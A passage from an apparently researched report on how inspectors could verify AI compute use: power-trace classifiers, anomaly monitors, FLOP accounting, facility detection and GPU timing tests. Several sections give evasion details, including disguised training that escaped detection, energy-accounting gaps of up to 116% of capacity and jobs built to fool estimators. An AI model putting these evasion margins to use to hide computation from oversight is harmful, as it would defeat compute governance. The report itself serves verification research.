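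To follow the cycle, the meter needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32%. The standard power reading on an H100 also averages over one second, so it would probably blur the same pattern.

Published measurements support the simulation of training, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Inference on large batches of stored text and the circuit that controls a chip's power can also produce a regular cycle.

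### When most alarms are false

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of the windows their classifier flagged as training were training. This figure, called precision, depends on how common training is. Their error rates imply that just over half of the test windows were training. An inspector looking for hidden training in a data centre devoted to inference would expect very little of it.

Suppose that 1% of windows are training. Out of 100,000 windows, 1,000 are training and the classifier flags 989 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 99,000, or 3,029 windows. Of the 4,018 alarms, only about 25% are correct. The same calculation for other shares of training gives:

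| Share of windows that are training | Correct alarms per 100,000 windows | False alarms per 100,000 windows | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (close to the test data) | 53,406 | 1,408 | 97% |
| 10% | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

Each chip produces a new window every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day. A chip that never runs training would trigger about 176 false alarms a day, and 1,000 such chips would trigger about 176,000. The inspector could require a higher estimated probability before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

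### Combining windows

The inspector can also wait for several alarms in a row. A training window is about 32 times as likely to trigger an alarm as any other window (98.9% divided by 3.06%). If the odds of training are 1 to 99 before any alarm, one alarm raises the probability of training to 25%. A second independent alarm would raise it to 91%, and a third to 99.7%.

The windows are not independent, though. Consecutive windows in Rahman and Tajdari's data share half their readings. Even windows an hour apart may come from the same program on the same chip, and a program mistaken for training once will probably be mistaken for it again. In an extreme case, the 3.06% could come entirely from a few legitimate programs that trigger an alarm in every window. Observing for longer would then increase the inspector's confidence without improving accuracy. Observing more chips has the same drawback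 if they are all working on one job.

In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the most effective disguise they tried hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so on average about 78 would trigger an alarm, compared with three at an honest facility. If the windows were independent, almost every disguised run could be detected from a day's alarm count.

The statistical test failed to detect 13% of the disguised runs over a full day when limited to one false alarm per 1,000 honest facilities. A run's visibility depended on the length of its training cycle, which stayed roughly the same all day. Some runs triggered alarms in only 1–7% of their windows, hardly more than honest work would. For 25 of the 200 runs, the test would probably never have raised an alarm, however long it continued. But in a small-scale experiment, the disguise meant that the operator needed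 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

An inspector needs to know how often whole jobs cause false alarms over days or weeks, and error rates for single time windows do not show this.

### Comparing a chip with a known-good profile

Classifiers can also fail on legitimate work that their developers did not anticipate. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to new recordings from an H200. The version that had learned from disguised training flagged every window in which the chip was processing prompts, although it had also learned from inference of that kind. The other version flagged only 2.4% of these windows but missed one of three disguised training runs entirely. The two studies measured current slightly differently, which may explain part of the failure.

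An alternative is to record what a chip does during approved work and raise an alarm when it does something else. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this type, designed to protect GPU programs from outside attackers. The system records performance counters during trusted runs and divides the recording into segments, usually one for each kernel. Small marker programs before and after each kernel show where the segments begin and end. The system then compares segments from later runs with the trusted versions and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

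Almusaddar and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on two NVIDIA GPUs. Average detection rates were between 95% and 100%, and average false-positive rates were between 2% and 9%. A sorting program had the worst result, with 87% detection and 25% false positives. Its kernels finished so quickly that the counters produced fewer than 20 readings for each. Running other programs on the same GPU also made the recordings less similar to the trusted ones.

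ShadowScope also describes a version with the comparison built into the chip to get faster readings. In a simulation of a much older and smaller GPU, this version slowed programs by 4.6% on average. Neither version has been tested against hidden training. ShadowScope also assumes that whoever runs the program wants the protection and that nobody can tamper with the counters. An inspector could not make either assumption about an operator.

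Kimpson adapted the idea to oversight. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the inspector records examples of that activity with an external current probe. In the experiment, the declared activities were processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to these recordings. This algorithm repeatedly divides the data at random and flags a segment of a recording as unusual if it takes only a few divisions to separate it from the rest. It doesn't need recordings of a chip training a model.

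The monitor checked a five-second window every second and raised an alarm when at least three of the last five windows were unusual. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. In separate tests on single windows, it flagged at least 99.9% of training, including training disguised in five ways. But the model had only 168 million parameters, the disguises were not designed to beat this monitor, and they did not include the type that was hardest to detect in the two earlier studies.

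The only false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work came while the chip was idle. But the chip spent only about half an hour generating text, which is too short to establish a low false-alarm rate for that work. Zero false alarms in half an hour is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour.

An alarm from this monitor means the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but does not itself prove a violation. The approach would work better at a facility that runs a few declared models than in a public cloud, where customers constantly start new programs.

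The monitor also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for almost all idle periods, so the mistake was obvious. The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When only the second set included idle time, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. This mistake was much harder to notice because the monitor also raised no false alarms.

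If the reference recordings include training, the monitor can miss later training in the same way, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording. Conditions also change from day to day. In a rough check, a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions and occasionally running known training to check that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of the known training windows, and the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%. This check can still miss smaller faults, because openly run training is easier to detect than training disguised as declared work.

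## Estimating how much computation was done

Legal limits on training runs are set in numbers of operations (FLOP), so an inspector who has recognized a training run still has to check whether it exceeded the limit. One way to do this is compute accounting, in which the inspector works out how much computation the chips at a site did, or could have done, in a given period and subtracts the jobs that the operator has declared and shown to be real. If the remainder is too small for a prohibited training run, the operator cannot have hidden one on those chips. No meter counts FLOP, so the inspector has to measure hours, energy or the pattern of a signal and convert the result into operations using other figures, many of which come from the operator.

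### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

For language models, the formula for MFU is:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second

Suppose a cluster of H100s trains a 70-billion-parameter model at 1,000 tokens per second per chip. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each chip does 4.2 × 10¹⁴ required operations a second, or 42% of its peak.

The chips usually do more arithmetic than that. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards some and recomputes them. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes these repeated operations. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, and the HFU in this example is 57%. Inference has no backward pass, so its HFU and MFU are normally the same.

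The EU's legal total excludes recomputation, so in this example, an inspector who counted operations perfectly from energy use would overestimate that total by a third.

### The nearest thing to a FLOP meter

The closest substitute for a FLOP meter uses two of the chip's own readings. NVIDIA engineers describe it in a paper on monitoring the company's large GPU clusters (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*). Their measure, Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working, adjusted for clock speed:

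OFU = tensor-core activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

If an H100's tensor cores are active in 60% of cycles and their clock runs at 1,500 MHz, compared with a maximum of 1,830 MHz, OFU is 49%. In tests on single matrix multiplications of known size, OFU was typically within 1 to 3 percentage points of the true utilization. It tended to be slightly too high because the chip divides matrices into fixed-size tiles, fills incomplete tiles with zeros, and multiplies those zeros too.

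OFU is a share of the peak, which depends on the number format. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. An OFU of 40% could therefore mean about 400 trillion or 800 trillion operations a second, and the counter does not show which.

Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the MFU reported by the training software in 608 production jobs, each running on 8 to 5,888 H100s. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but in individual jobs the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points. For a video model trained on 256 newer chips, the reported MFU was 26% while OFU was 34%, because OFU includes recomputation.

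Some of the largest gaps came from errors in the software. One job trained a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The software reported an MFU of 54%, but OFU was 26%. The software had used too large a size for part of the model, and the corrected MFU was 18%. This accidental error overstated the computation by a factor of about three. In compute accounting, a similar error would make a declared job appear to account for far more chip time than it used. An inspector would need to check the FLOP count of each declared job, as well as whether the job took place.

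### Counting chip-hours

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out three methods of compute accounting that use sensors outside the chips. The simplest counts the hours that chips were active and assumes that the operator used them efficiently. Electricity meters on the supply to each server could provide the count, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to discourage interference. The inspector then calculates how many chip-hours the declared jobs explain:

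chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU)

For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares one training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At an MFU of 50%, the run accounts for about 556,000 chip-hours, leaving 23% of the total unexplained. At 40%, it accounts for about 694,000, leaving 4%. Below about 38.6%, the run could not have finished in 30 days.

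A cautious inspector assumes a high MFU. If the operator achieved 50% but the inspector assumed 40%, the operator would have about 164,000 spare chip-hours, enough for another 3 × 10²³ FLOP at the same efficiency, but the inspector would count only 26,000 as unexplained.

This caution disadvantages honest operators with less efficient software. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly achieve an MFU of around 50% in training, but Pedersen and colleagues found an average of half that in the jobs they studied, though they describe 35–50% as the healthy range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady training of the Beam language model on NVIDIA's recent B300 chip, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. If an inspector assumed 50%, a developer with an MFU of 18% could account for only 36% of its chip-hours and would appear to be hiding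 most of its computation.

Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed MFU on what others have achieved with similar jobs and clusters, or on a theoretical model of the job. The inspector could also help the operator reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation, though they note that this would amount to transferring technology. The inspector may even need to check the chip's peak speed, because a chip maker in the operator's country could understate it. The inspector could do this by comparing the chip with a known one or scanning its circuits.

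The size of the site also matters, because a treaty or law limits the absolute number of operations. In the example, the 23% of unexplained time would be enough for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. At a site with 100,000 chips and the same proportions, the unexplained time could hide an entire frontier training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold.

### Converting energy into operations

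A second method estimates the number of operations from the energy that the chips use. Power is energy per second, so multiplying it by the number of operations per joule gives operations per second. Adding these up over the period gives the total:

N = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

Here N is the number of operations the hardware performed, P(t) is the power in watts at time t, and η(t) is the number of operations the chip gets from each joule at that time. The inspector compares N with the operations that the declared jobs explain:

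hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × (HFU / MFU)

The ratio of HFU to MFU accounts for recomputation. If the energy used implies 1.33 × 10²⁴ operations and the operator declares 10²⁴, repeating the whole forward pass would explain the difference. Without recomputation, a quarter of the estimated operations would be unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector assume a low ratio and require the operator to stay within it. A ratio of 1 would be the strictest rule, but it would forbid recomputation and make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better, where the ratio is already 1.

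η is harder to estimate because it varies with what the chip is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on an A100 across many matrix multiplications. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format. With 16-bit numbers alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some values flip more transistors than others.

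An A100 that draws 300 watts for an hour uses 1.08 million joules. If the inspector knows the chip used 16-bit numbers, these measurements imply between 4.9 × 10¹⁷ and 9.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the number format is unknown, the range is 5.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10¹⁸.

The inspector may therefore have several possible totals, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could then account for the chip's time by producing the results of one of these possible jobs.

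### Tests on ordinary training jobs

Converting energy to FLOPs can be fairly accurate for a familiar type of job. In 2026, a researcher tested this on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with a built-in GPU. The estimator subtracted the energy used by the idle board, memory traffic and other fixed overheads, then divided the rest by the energy per FLOP. The researcher fitted these quantities on 14 small training jobs with known FLOP counts and tested the estimator on seven others, repeating this for 200 random splits of the 21 jobs. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits the estimate for at least one job was off by more than 10%.

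A follow-up tested 88 training configurations on two V100s, an older data-centre chip. The estimator's median error was 12.9% using power alone and 15.1% when it also used memory activity and traffic between the chips. A small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%. The runs were short and used random text, and all jobs on each machine used the same number format, which removed the largest source of variation in energy per operation.

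The researcher then designed training jobs to mislead the estimator. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. An error of that size would make a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP appear to be below the EU threshold. The same person built the estimator and tried to defeat it, so a separate team might find other weaknesses.

Enskat and Wiesner worked in the other direction, predicting power from MFU so that engineers can simulate the energy use of planned training runs. They fitted a straight line for each of six chip models, and the average error in predicted power ranged from 3.5% to 13.7%. Estimating MFU from power magnifies these errors. On the A100, power rose by 4.49 watts for each percentage point of MFU, and the average error was 11%. At 300 watts, an 11% error is 33 watts, or about 7 points of MFU, so an inspector could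 confuse an MFU of 28% with one of 21% or 35%.

The 3.5% error is even less useful to an inspector. It is for the L4, a small chip that drew 63 watts at an MFU of 0.5% and 70 watts at 22.3%. Its power draw is easy to predict because it barely changes, so an inspector can infer little from it about how much computation was done.

Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%. That error was measured on the same data used to fit the lines, and an inspector would have to learn the format and batch size from the operator. Enskat and Wiesner tested the method only for training on single chips. They expect it to work poorly for text generation, which is limited by memory speed.

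### How much a power meter can miss

An operator that wants to hide computation can exploit all of this uncertainty at once. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much extra work a power meter could miss, as a fraction of the machine's capacity during the observation period. They assumed the meter was perfect and the inspector had already confirmed the declared work and its number format. The upper limit was 1.16, so in the worst case an inspector could not use the energy total to rule out hidden work equal to everything the machine could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip runs some other formats faster than the declared one.

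This limit combines several worst cases that may not be possible together. To test how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same amount of energy, one honest and one with extra work. They hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity, so the true maximum for this chip and these assumptions lies between 41% and 116% of capacity.

More information lowers the upper limit:

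| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work that energy cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work and its number format | up to 116% |
| Also that any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | up to 66% |
| Instead, the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | up to 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as a realistic AI model, and that the chip was never cold and idle | up to 5.9% |

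The assumption about 16-bit numbers is plausible for frontier training, which rarely uses the lowest-precision formats. Re-running the declared work helps only if the inspector knows the original clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no deployable method can establish it independently. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 100%. The 5.9% figure also depends on measurements of only two configurations of one language model.

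Kimpson and colleagues took all of these numbers from the A100's built-in energy counter. An external meter would add its own errors. They did not calculate a limit for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips. They also used only the total energy. The pattern of power over time could rule out some of the hidden work that is consistent with the total.

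### Matching chip-hours to declared jobs

The remaining method in Baker and colleagues' report uses that pattern. The inspector again counts active chip-hours, but accounts for an hour only if the physical signal looks like a job that the operator has declared and the inspector has verified:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the expected physical signature

This requires no estimate of MFU or of operations per joule, but the inspector needs to know what signals each declared job should produce, either from running it on similar trusted hardware or from a model of the job. In the test of declared inference described in the previous section, Kimpson instead recorded the expected signals on the monitored chip itself.

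A matching signal shows what kind of work a chip was doing, but not necessarily how much. Kimpson's monitor is designed to ignore the strength of the current, and its probe registers only changes in current, so the recordings cannot also be used to measure energy. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might be able to complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours while producing the same signature for the full time. They recommend research into whether this is feasible and which additional measurements would detect it.

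The signature method can address a weakness of simple chip-hour counting. If an operator secretly improved its software and exceeded the assumed MFU, the declared job would finish early and leave time for other work. Baker and colleagues point out that the improvement might change the job's power pattern, which would alert the inspector.

### Metering a whole facility

The inspector also has to decide where to measure electricity use. A few standard meters can cover an entire data centre, whereas precise readings for individual chips may require a new component inside every server. But a facility meter also records the electricity used by other processors, network equipment and cooling, which the inspector has to estimate and subtract.

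Small errors in this estimate can be significant. Suppose a site draws 10 megawatts and its 10,000 H100s use 7 of them. If the inspector overestimates the other equipment's 3 megawatts by 10%, the extra 0.3 megawatts could power about 430 more H100s at full load. Over 30 days at an MFU of 50%, those chips could do about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is well below the EU threshold, but the same percentage error at a larger site would leave room for more computation.

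An operator could also use power that bypasses the meter. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. These checks can reveal extra chips at a known site, but they cannot reveal an undeclared site.

### Finding undeclared sites

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt facility needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt facility can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt facility, with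 about 100 H100s and their cooling, fits in a 12-metre container.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and operators may be able to hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

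Inspectors could also use electricity records to search for data centres. Unlike most commercial buildings, an AI data centre often draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters, paper mills and chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Inspectors would need electricity companies to cooperate, and a site with its own generators might not appear in their records.

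A facility near the detection limit could still do a lot of training. At an MFU of 40%, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and 1,000 chips would take about 290 days. An operator could also divide the work among several small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect this to become easier as distributed training methods improve, and warn that a treaty might therefore have to cover even relatively small data centres.

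Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than rely on finding secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and their memory, so an inspector could record new chips as they leave production. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI matched only 15% of all the chips to specific facilities, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to their owners, but around a million might still have no known owner.

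## Testing a chip by timing its answers

Meters, sensors and counters are only useful if the operator has not interfered with them. An inspector could instead send a chip a new task and time how long it takes to return the correct answer. The answer should come late if the chip is busy with other work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built four such tests and found clear delays when a language model was running on the same chip. They present the results as heuristic evidence, not proof, and did not set deadlines for the answers or measure error rates.

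### What the inspector has to trust

The inspector starts each test by generating a random number. The task depends on this number, so the operator cannot prepare answers in advance or reuse old ones. The host passes the task to the GPU and returns the result, often as a short digest. The inspector checks that the answer is correct and measures the time between sending the task and receiving the answer.

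Monfared and colleagues describe four settings in which this could be useful:

- The inspector trusts neither the host nor the GPU. This is the hardest case and the one they focus on.
- The inspector trusts a protected area of the host's processor, which can create the tasks and record the answers, but not the GPU.
- The host and GPU both run in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. This protects the data in a job, though researchers have broken it, and it does not guarantee an account of how much of the chip is in use.
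- The inspector trusts the whole host, for example because it is tamper-resistant, but not the GPU.

A trusted host could time the GPU directly, without any network delay.

### A search puzzle

In the first test, the inspector sends a random number and a target, and the GPU has to find an input whose hash is below the target. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, so the only known method is to try many inputs, which a GPU can do in parallel. The inspector can check the answer by computing just one hash. Bitcoin uses similar puzzles, known as proof of work. Monfared and colleagues chose a hash function that needs a lot of memory, which makes the puzzle harder to solve efficiently on ordinary processors or specialized hashing chips.

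The solving time depends partly on luck. If a chip tries R inputs per second and each succeeds with probability p, the average time is 1/(R × p), but individual times vary so widely that their standard deviation equals the average. On an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre chip, the average was 19.0 seconds when the chip had no other work and 33.3 seconds when it was also running TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. An idle T4 would still take longer than 33.3 seconds on about 17% of puzzles.

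The inspector therefore has to add up the times for many puzzles, and Monfared and colleagues recommend at least 20. An idle T4 would take a little over six minutes on average to solve 20 puzzles. With a deadline of 530 seconds (just under nine minutes), an idle chip would miss it about 5% of the time, and a chip running TinyLlama would meet it about 18% of the time.

### A sequential calculation

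The second test gives more predictable times. The GPU starts with a number g, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number N, and repeats this T times:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up the calculation. Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can take a shortcut, so the operator must not know them. The GPU also returns a short proof, which lets the inspector check the answer without repeating all the squarings. Cryptographers call this scheme a verifiable delay function.

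One such calculation would leave most of a GPU idle, so the test runs many at once. On a T4, a batch of 256 calculations, each with about a million squarings, took 5.22 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds over 100 runs. Doubling the number of squarings roughly doubled the time. Because the timing is so predictable, a single late answer is much more informative than in the search puzzle.

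### Large matrix multiplications

The squarings run on the GPU's general-purpose cores. The third test checks the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models. The GPU uses the inspector's random number to generate two matrices, each with 32,768 rows and columns, then multiplies them and hashes the product. It repeats this with new matrices until the hash is below a target.

To check the product C of matrices A and B, the inspector can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 11,000 times less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. An incorrect product has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one check, and at most a 1/32 chance of passing all five checks used in the experiments. GPUs round their results, so the inspector has to allow small differences or use whole-number arithmetic.

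The check also requires the matrix product itself, which contains about a billion numbers. At two bytes each, sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 1.7 seconds, almost as long as the test. An inspector would do better to stop timing when the hash arrives and collect the matrix afterwards.

### How much a running model delays the answer

Monfared and colleagues repeated the three tests while the same GPU ran language models. The average times, in seconds, were:

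| Test | GPU | No other work | TinyLlama (2 GB) | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | T4 | 19.0 | 33.3 | 51.6 | – |
| Sequential calculation | T4 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 (Llama-2, 12 GB) |
| Matrix multiplications | H100 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 (Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB) |

Every model caused a delay, but the length of the delay does not identify the model. Llama-2 used the most memory of the three models in the sequential test and caused the shortest delay. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models mainly use the tensor cores and so compete less with the squarings. The tests also don't show whether the delay can distinguish training from inference, because all the competing jobs were inference. If the operator is allowed to serve a model on the chip, a late answer may only mean that the chip is doing so. The tests are easier to interpret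 on a chip that should be idle, or whose operator has promised to keep a fixed share of it free.

The times in the table come from timers on the machine being tested, not from a remote inspector's clock. The baseline for the matrix test is also uncertain. In another experiment with the same matrix size and difficulty, an H100 with no reported competing work averaged 1.3 seconds instead of 2.3. The paper does not explain the difference, which is larger than the delay caused by TinyLlama.

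### Checking whether data are in the chip's memory

The fourth test checks whether the inspector's data is still in the GPU's own memory. The inspector first fills part of the memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress. Later, at an unpredictable moment, the inspector sends a new random number. The GPU must then compute a hash by reading from scattered places in the data, where each read depends on the result of the one before. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower connection, which delays the answer.

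Monfared and colleagues tried this with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory. In 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the host's memory, and the two cases were easy to tell apart. They also ran the test over a network while the GPU was running language models. Qwen2.5-72B needed 48 gigabytes, so the model and the data did not both fit in the GPU's memory, and answers came visibly later than with the smaller models.

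TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-7B fit easily in the remaining 36 gigabytes, so this test limits what a chip can hold but doesn't show whether the chip is in use. At 16 bytes per parameter, 36 gigabytes is enough to train a model with about two billion parameters. An operator could split a larger model across many chips, but would need more chips than usual.

### The cost of testing

The three calculation tests take up the capacity they measure. Monfared and colleagues ran each method for ten minutes alongside five language models with 1.1 to 72 billion parameters. The calculation tests, which ran continuously, raised the GPU's average power draw, used additional memory and noticeably reduced the number of tokens the models produced per second. The memory test had a negligible effect on power and speed because it ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart. But it occupied 60 gigabytes throughout,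 more than 60% of the chip's memory.

An inspector could run the calculation tests less often. A five-second test once an hour would use only 0.14% of the chip's time, but the rest of the hour would go unchecked, and the operator could pause other work while the chip answered. The memory test is less vulnerable to this because putting 60 gigabytes of data back takes time, which would make the answer noticeably late.

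### Setting a fair deadline

A chip whose operator is hiding nothing can also be slow because it is hot. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), a study of Amazon's training clusters, gives an example of a GPU whose clock slowed from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz as it warmed from 50°C to 77°C. At the lower speed, a calculation limited by the clock takes 40% longer. With the same slowdown, the sequential test on an idle T4 would take 7.2 seconds, longer than it took with TinyLlama running. An inspector could correct for the clock speed, but would have to get it from the telemetry that the test was meant to replace.

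A chip can be slow even when its clock speed is normal. Liu and colleagues found that servers drawing 10–15% less power than the cluster average did noticeably less arithmetic, although their clock speeds and utilization looked normal. Ageing memory can also slow a chip without causing an error.

Chips of the same model also differ. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani et al., 2022) analyzed over 18,800 hours of data from several large clusters and found that performance varied by 8% on average among GPUs of the same model. Some chips were up to 1.5 times slower than the median. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik et al., 2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 of Meta's GPUs. The time for the same multiplication varied by between 1.6% and 14% from chip to chip, depending on the hardware and the cluster. When one typical GPU repeated a multiplication 1,000 times, the time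 varied by between 1% and 6.5%.

It would be fairer to compare each chip with its own earlier results than with an average for its model. The inspector would have to make sure the chip was running nothing else during those earlier tests, since an operator could make it look slow to get a longer deadline.

A deadline can also be too generous if the operator has a faster program than the inspector expects. The chip could then finish the test early and use the remaining time for other work. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this problem in an earlier timing test that checks whether anyone has tampered with the code on an A100 GPU. Its checksum program used 99% of the chip's peak instruction rate, leaving almost no room to speed it up. The program was about 230% faster than a version produced by NVIDIA's standard tools, so a deadline based on an ordinary program can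 leave a lot of spare time.

To set a tight deadline, the inspector needs detailed knowledge of the chip. Ivanov and colleagues assume that it knows the exact GPU model, number of cores, memory design and clock speed. The average time in their test was 0.4941 seconds, and they set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations later, at 0.4964. Adding a single instruction to the program's loop raised the time to at least 0.4966 seconds, which is detectable because it is 0.2 milliseconds past the deadline. That margin is far too small for a test over the internet, so the inspector's program has to run in a protected area of the same machine.

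Honest chips would miss this deadline about 0.5% of the time, in which case the test starts again. At this rate, if an inspector tested each chip once a minute on average, as in the memory experiments, each would cause about seven false alarms a day. Repeating the test would remove most false alarms caused by chance, but not those from a chip that is always slow.

For a remote test, the inspector also needs to know how long messages usually take and how much this varies. The remote memory experiments used a network delay of 25 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a five-second calculation but matters more when the inspector has to detect a difference of 350 milliseconds. Golden and colleagues found that some exchanges between servers took up to ten times as long as usual. If the inspector's connection behaved similarly, delays could occasionally reach 250 milliseconds, which is most of that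 difference. Longer calculations reduce the problem, but they also take more of the chip's time.

### Whether the right chip answered

A correct answer on time shows that some hardware had enough free capacity, but the operator could have passed the task to another chip. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences between GPU models to check that an answer came from the expected model. This would rule out help from a different model but not from a second chip of the same model. They consider that acceptable, but it would not be enough for an inspector who wanted to know about one particular chip.

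Individual chips may have recognizable timing patterns. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how long each core of a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern on an RTX 5090 barely changed during six hours at full load, and a classifier separated its cores from those of an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. These are different products, and the experiment did not test whether the method can separate two chips of the same model. The paper relies on earlier research for that.

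The same kind of measurement can show the class of a chip. A V100's memory behaved as one unit, while the cores of an H200 split into two equal groups, as did those of a B200. The B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and its cores took 15.5 nanoseconds longer to reach memory on the other piece than on their own.

Network timing can also narrow down where a chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a machine that replies with a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds can be at most 79 kilometres away. With timings from 168 places, Alpay and Alpay located a B200 to within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. A host can add delay but cannot make signals travel faster, so a quick reply is strong evidence that a machine is nearby, but a slow one does not show that it is far away. Alpay and Alpay recommend the method for cooperative hosts,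 since an operator with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

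## Recovering a model's architecture from outside the chip

A model's architecture is the number, function, size and connections of its layers, not including the weights. Security researchers have recovered architectures from magnetic fields, power draw and temperature, often with more than 90% accuracy. However, they mostly tested small models running on a single chip, and no published study appears to have used these signals to check an operator's declared architecture.

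Such a check would be useful because the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6PD, depends on the number of parameters, which follows from the architecture. The transformer, the standard design for language models, repeats the same kind of layer many times. In each layer, attention matrices relate the tokens of a text to one another, and feed-forward matrices then process each token separately. If the model represents a token with d numbers, a typical layer has four attention matrices of size d × d and two feed-forward matrices of size d × 4d. For L layers, the total is about:

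P ≈ 12 × L × d²

A model with 80 layers and a width of d = 8,192 has about 64 billion parameters. An operator that declared only 40 layers of the same width would halve the training compute it appeared to have used. An inspector who could count the layers from outside the chip would detect the false declaration.

### Why layers leave separate marks

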